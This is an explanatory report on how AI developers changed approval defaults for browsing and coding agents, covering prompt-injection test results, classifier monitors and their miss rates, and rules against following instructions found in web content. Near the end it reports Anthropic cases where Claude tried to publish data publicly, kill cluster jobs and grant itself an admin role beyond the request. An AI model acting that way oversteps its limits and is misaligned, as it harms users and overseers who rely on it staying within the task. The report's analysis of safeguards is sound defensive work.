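Nobody has published a value of *c* for ordinary purchases and messages by a released browsing agent. A developer could measure it much as Anthropic did, by changing the shoe size or the email's recipient in one request and counting how many people notice. The result would probably be higher than 13.6%, since the user knows which shoes they wanted and sees far fewer requests.

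When *c* is low, making the agent ask more reliably prevents few additional mistakes. Raising the rate at which it asks from 92% to 100% would prevent only about one more mistake in every hundred, while doubling *c* to 0.272 would double the share prevented to 25%. People may be able to improve without checking more often. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent on tasks that contained hidden errors, such as a billing total that treated refunds wrongly. They did better in a later round because they checked the right things and understood the results better, not because they made more checks.

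Asking more often can also lower *c*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending too many decisions to a person can make an agent less safe because the person gets tired. In the example above, an agent that went from asking 92% of the time to every time would gain nothing if the extra requests reduced the user's catch rate from 13.6% to 12.5%.

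## How have developers changed the defaults since 2024?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made their agents stop less often for routine approval. OpenAI's cloud browser could not pay for anything at first, but now it can if the user confirms. Anthropic, by contrast, used to let Claude in Chrome buy things after asking the user and now forbids it to buy anything.

The exact dates of many of these changes are unknown. Anthropic's release notes leave out most changes to Claude in Chrome's rules, so the best evidence is often two dated copies of the same help page, which show only that a rule changed sometime between those dates.

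### OpenAI's refusals and watch mode

OpenAI presented its January 2025 rules for Operator as a cautious start. Operator refused banking transactions and stock trading, and watch mode paused it in webmail if the user left. OpenAI graded actions by severity and reversibility. It also kept the first release small so that it could see how people used the agent and strengthen the safeguards before offering it more widely.

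ChatGPT agent, released that July, kept the ban on transfers between accounts but refused high-stakes financial tasks 89% of the time, down from 98% for the later version of Operator. OpenAI didn't explain the drop or say how many tasks it tested, so chance may account for some of the difference.

OpenAI made watch mode stricter at the same time. It had applied on certain websites in Operator. In ChatGPT agent, it started when the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. A user who asked the agent to check a bank balance and then compare flights would have had to keep watching during the flight search.

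OpenAI added protections to ChatGPT agent because it could use more tools at once, so a successful prompt injection could do more damage. OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent and limited what its command line could fetch from the internet. It said it might revisit all three restrictions. Watch mode seems to have ended with ChatGPT agent.

### Rules that OpenAI can edit

In March 2026, OpenAI switched from a confirmation policy fixed by training to written rules, so that it could correct problems faster and developers could adapt the rules. It did not launch the option for users to set their own rules.

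As a side effect, outsiders will find later changes harder to follow. OpenAI usually publishes a system card with a major new model, but it can now edit the written policy without releasing anything.

OpenAI has both tightened and loosened its rule on payments. Operator and ChatGPT agent could complete a purchase once the user confirmed it. The cloud browser could not at first, but it could by late November 2026. As with Operator, OpenAI launched the cloud browser with strict limits, but this time it relaxed them within about four months.

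### Claude in Chrome's first year

Anthropic also started with strict limits. In the August 2025 pilot, Claude asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites. The company promised to expand access gradually as its defences against prompt injection improved.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* record several changes that autumn to how closely users had to follow the work:

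- On 16 September, Anthropic expanded the pilot from 1,000 to 10,000 users and let Claude keep working while the user was in another tab.
- On 29 September, it added notifications for when Claude needed permission, so that people could do other things in the meantime.
- On 24 November, it opened the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan and added plan approval and recurring tasks. Once the user had approved a plan, Claude could finish the work "without asking for permission until it's done".

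In watch mode, ChatGPT agent stopped in a sensitive context if the user left the conversation, while Claude kept working and sent a notification if it needed an answer. Anthropic presented the changes as conveniences and gave no safety reason for them.

Either the November description of plan approval was also too simple, or Anthropic later tightened the rule. An archived copy of Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude in Chrome* from 10 March 2026 states that even after a user approves a plan, Claude stops for "certain high-risk actions" and for anything outside the plan.

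In April 2026, Claude for Chrome users could choose between two modes, according to Flowhat's *What Is Claude for Chrome?* (2026), a personal blog post. In "Ask before acting", Claude proposed a plan and waited for approval. In "Act without asking", it worked almost entirely alone, although some actions were still supposed to need approval.

Anthropic began testing auto mode in Claude Code in late March. jc-aiwiki's *Anthropic What’s New*, a third-party copy of the company's notes, describes the mode as the "missing middle" between approving every action and skipping the checks. By 2 August, Anthropic had added it to Claude in Chrome as "Automatically approve" and renamed the two older modes.

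### From asking to refusing, and back

Anthropic also changed which actions Claude could take with the user's permission. The table compares the rules at four points. The December column comes from *Claude for Chrome*, an unofficial summary of the extension's instructions at the end of 2025, so it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own pages. "Not listed" means the action doesn't appear in the source.

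| Action | August 2025 pilot | 29 December 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy something | Ask | Ask | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Open a financial site | Blocked | Not listed | Not listed | Ask |
| Delete something permanently | Not listed | Prohibited | Prohibited | Ask |
| Change permission settings | Not listed | Prohibited | Ask | Ask |
| Follow instructions found in web content | Not listed | Ask | Prohibited | Prohibited |
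| Create an account | Not listed | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

If the December summary is accurate, Anthropic banned purchases sometime in the following seven months. The practical change was limited because Claude already couldn't enter card details in December. If a user pasted a card number into the chat, Claude was supposed to tell them to type it into the site themselves. The ban removed Claude's ability to finish an order, for example with a card the shop had saved.

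Anthropic has not described the ban on purchases consistently. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, which Anthropic had put online by 12 August 2026, includes purchases among the actions that Claude "still asks" about, but the permissions guide prohibited them on both 2 August and 30 August. Anthropic's undated product page, *Claude in Chrome*, says purchases "wait for you", which could mean either a confirmation or a hand-off. The guide is the most detailed of these sources, and its ban stayed the same in every copy from August to November. It is therefore probably the best evidence of the intended rule, though Claude may behave differently at a checkout.

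By 31 October 2026, Anthropic had changed its rule on financial sites so that Claude asks before opening one, according to its safety page. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still listed banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the sites blocked by default. The company may have forgotten to update that page. The safety page still had the newer rule on 1 December.

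Asking for confirmation instead of blocking bank sites lets Claude read a statement or compare account fees. It also makes the protection harder to enforce, because software can block a site by checking its web address, but the model or the classifier has to recognise which click on an allowed site would send money. Anthropic still strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts.

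Under the December rules, Claude was supposed to quote any instructions it found on a web page and ask the user whether to follow them, so an attack could succeed if the user didn't recognise it and said yes. The 2026 rules removed that question and forbid Claude to follow such instructions even with the user's permission. By contrast, the change to the rules on permanent deletion, made between 30 August and 12 November, relied more on the user's answer.

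Anthropic describes its prohibitions as a way to protect users, but doesn't explain in the guide why any particular action moved.

### Automatic approval becomes the default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on most individual and small-team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had chosen another default could keep it. Large companies and developers using the API still had to turn auto mode on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

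Anthropic made a similar change to Claude in Chrome within weeks. The permissions guide listed no default on 2 August, but by 30 August "Automatically approve" was the default in the Cowork side panel. Anthropic's *Release notes* did not include the change as of 4 September.

In October, Anthropic reported that auto mode was on by default in Claude Science, another of its apps that can run code. A day later, it announced that most Claude apps would start new sessions in auto mode from the following week, again with a delay for large companies. Automatic approval went from a research preview to the usual default in about seven months.

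Anthropic mainly argued that people approve nearly every request and often miss dangerous ones. It also argued that too many requests lead people to turn the checks off. The company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were turning the checks off, and the classifier has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May.

Productivity was another reason. Anthropic found that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, the people using it completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Auto mode may not have caused the increase, since the busiest programmers may have been the most likely to switch it on.

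Auto mode is stricter than manual approval in some ways. It ignores the broadest rules that Claude Code users had written to avoid approval requests. Its classifier is also designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside service. Users who want to do that have to change modes or run the command themselves, while in manual mode they could have approved it with a click.

Anthropic also removed a drawback that had discouraged people from using the check. In August, the Chrome guide warned that automatic approval, in which a classifier reviews each action, used up more of a subscriber's allowance than the other modes, including the one that skips every check. Anthropic had removed that warning by 12 November. The check still reduces privacy, because Anthropic can keep a copy of the screenshot that the classifier analyzes, according to the 1 December safety page.

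### What the new attack tests measured

For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's main evidence was a new set of prompt injection tests with stronger attacks from professional testers. Anthropic replaced its older test because none of the attacks in it worked against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without extra safeguards. The table gives the results for attacks that reached the model, including runs with the probes that scan web content.

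| Model | Extra safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Probes, as of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 | Current probes and classifier | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Current probes and classifier | 0.3% |

Much of the improvement came from the models themselves. Without extra safeguards, attacks worked far less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.5, while the 2025 probes had made little difference. The current probes and classifier stopped the attacks that still worked against Opus 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and judged them all low in severity.

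These are good results, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks. If it ran 300 attacks against a model and none worked, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. Attackers can also develop new methods, and Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target".

Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested the models in Claude Code with 72 attack scenarios, each repeated ten times. Anthropic paid for the work but didn't see the scenarios beforehand. No attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode. But even without permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode's classifier had almost no otherwise successful attacks to stop.

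The same test was more informative about OpenAI's Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so the results may already have been out of date. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, so it didn't test the safeguards in either company's Chrome extension.

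Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier more directly by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do by itself, so 7% isn't an estimate of how often the classifier fails in normal use.

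These tests all involve attacks, but a browsing agent can also make ordinary mistakes. Suppose a user asks Claude to send a quote to a client called Anna Price, and Claude picks a different Anna Price from the address book. There is no hidden instruction to detect, and the action appears to match the request. In manual mode, the user would at least have a chance to notice the wrong address.

The classifier can catch some mistakes of Claude's own. Anthropic describes three cases among its staff:

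- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public website.
- Claude tried to shut down processes across a large computing cluster, which would have ended training work on hundreds of processors.
- Asked to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

These examples are useful, but Anthropic selected them, and in each one Claude's action was either plainly destructive or far beyond the request. A mistake like choosing the wrong Anna Price would be much harder to catch. To measure how much protection users lose, Anthropic could run Claude in Chrome on ordinary tasks in both modes and count the mistakes that take effect. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 when it counted Operator's errors on 100 typical requests.

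### Changes at other companies

Some other developers have added confirmations. Perplexity added some to Comet in November 2025, and Google added one to auto browse between April and August 2026. Google also increased the number of kinds of action that need approval from four with its Gemini 2.5 computer-use model to seven with Gemini 3.

Microsoft Research loosened its rule in May 2026 by letting Fara1.5 accept pre-approval for purchases. It wanted to avoid blocking useful work, which is similar to Anthropic's argument for automatic approval. But Fara1.5 relies on what the user wrote in advance, while Anthropic uses a classifier to judge each action.

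### The dispute over automatic approval

When Anthropic's Chrome pilot still asked for confirmation by default, Willison (2025) wrote that he had trouble imagining how releasing browsing agents could be a good idea without "100% reliable protection". Anthropic's results in attack tests have improved greatly since then but don't meet that standard, and Claude now asks less often than the version he criticised did.

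In March 2026, Anthropic began letting people direct Claude on their computer from a phone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that month that a user who is elsewhere can't watch the screen closely. He was comfortable with the feature on an isolated computer containing nothing important, but not on one with the owner's normal Chrome setup or email.

That objection applies to Claude in Chrome because the extension works with the accounts the user is already signed in to. Anthropic similarly recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, but users have to set up that profile themselves, while automatic approval is already on.

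Channel Insider's *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* described the trade-off as programmers making fewer permission decisions themselves because more are made automatically. Under Anthropic's terms for Claude in Chrome, users remain responsible for everything it does for them, including messages it sends. So if the classifier wrongly allows an email, the user is responsible for it even though they were never asked to approve it.

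Anthropic replies that critics should compare the classifier with how people actually respond to requests, not with a user who reads every one. SiliconANGLE (2025) had made a similar point the day after the pilot began, warning that all computer users eventually develop "automation bias". Anthropic also notes that people can still choose manual approval for work such as sending messages.

That reply is more convincing for Claude Code than for the browser. Anthropic has evidence that people miss dangerous commands among dozens of routine ones, but it has published no such test of people using Claude in Chrome. The advice to switch modes also helps only to a limited extent, because sending messages is one of the most common uses of a browsing agent and many people never change a default.

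Anthropic could keep most of the benefit by letting the classifier handle routine steps but having Claude ask the user before it sends any message, as OpenAI advises developers to do. Anthropic already requires explicit permission for permanent deletions in every mode, and an email to the wrong person can be just as hard to undo.
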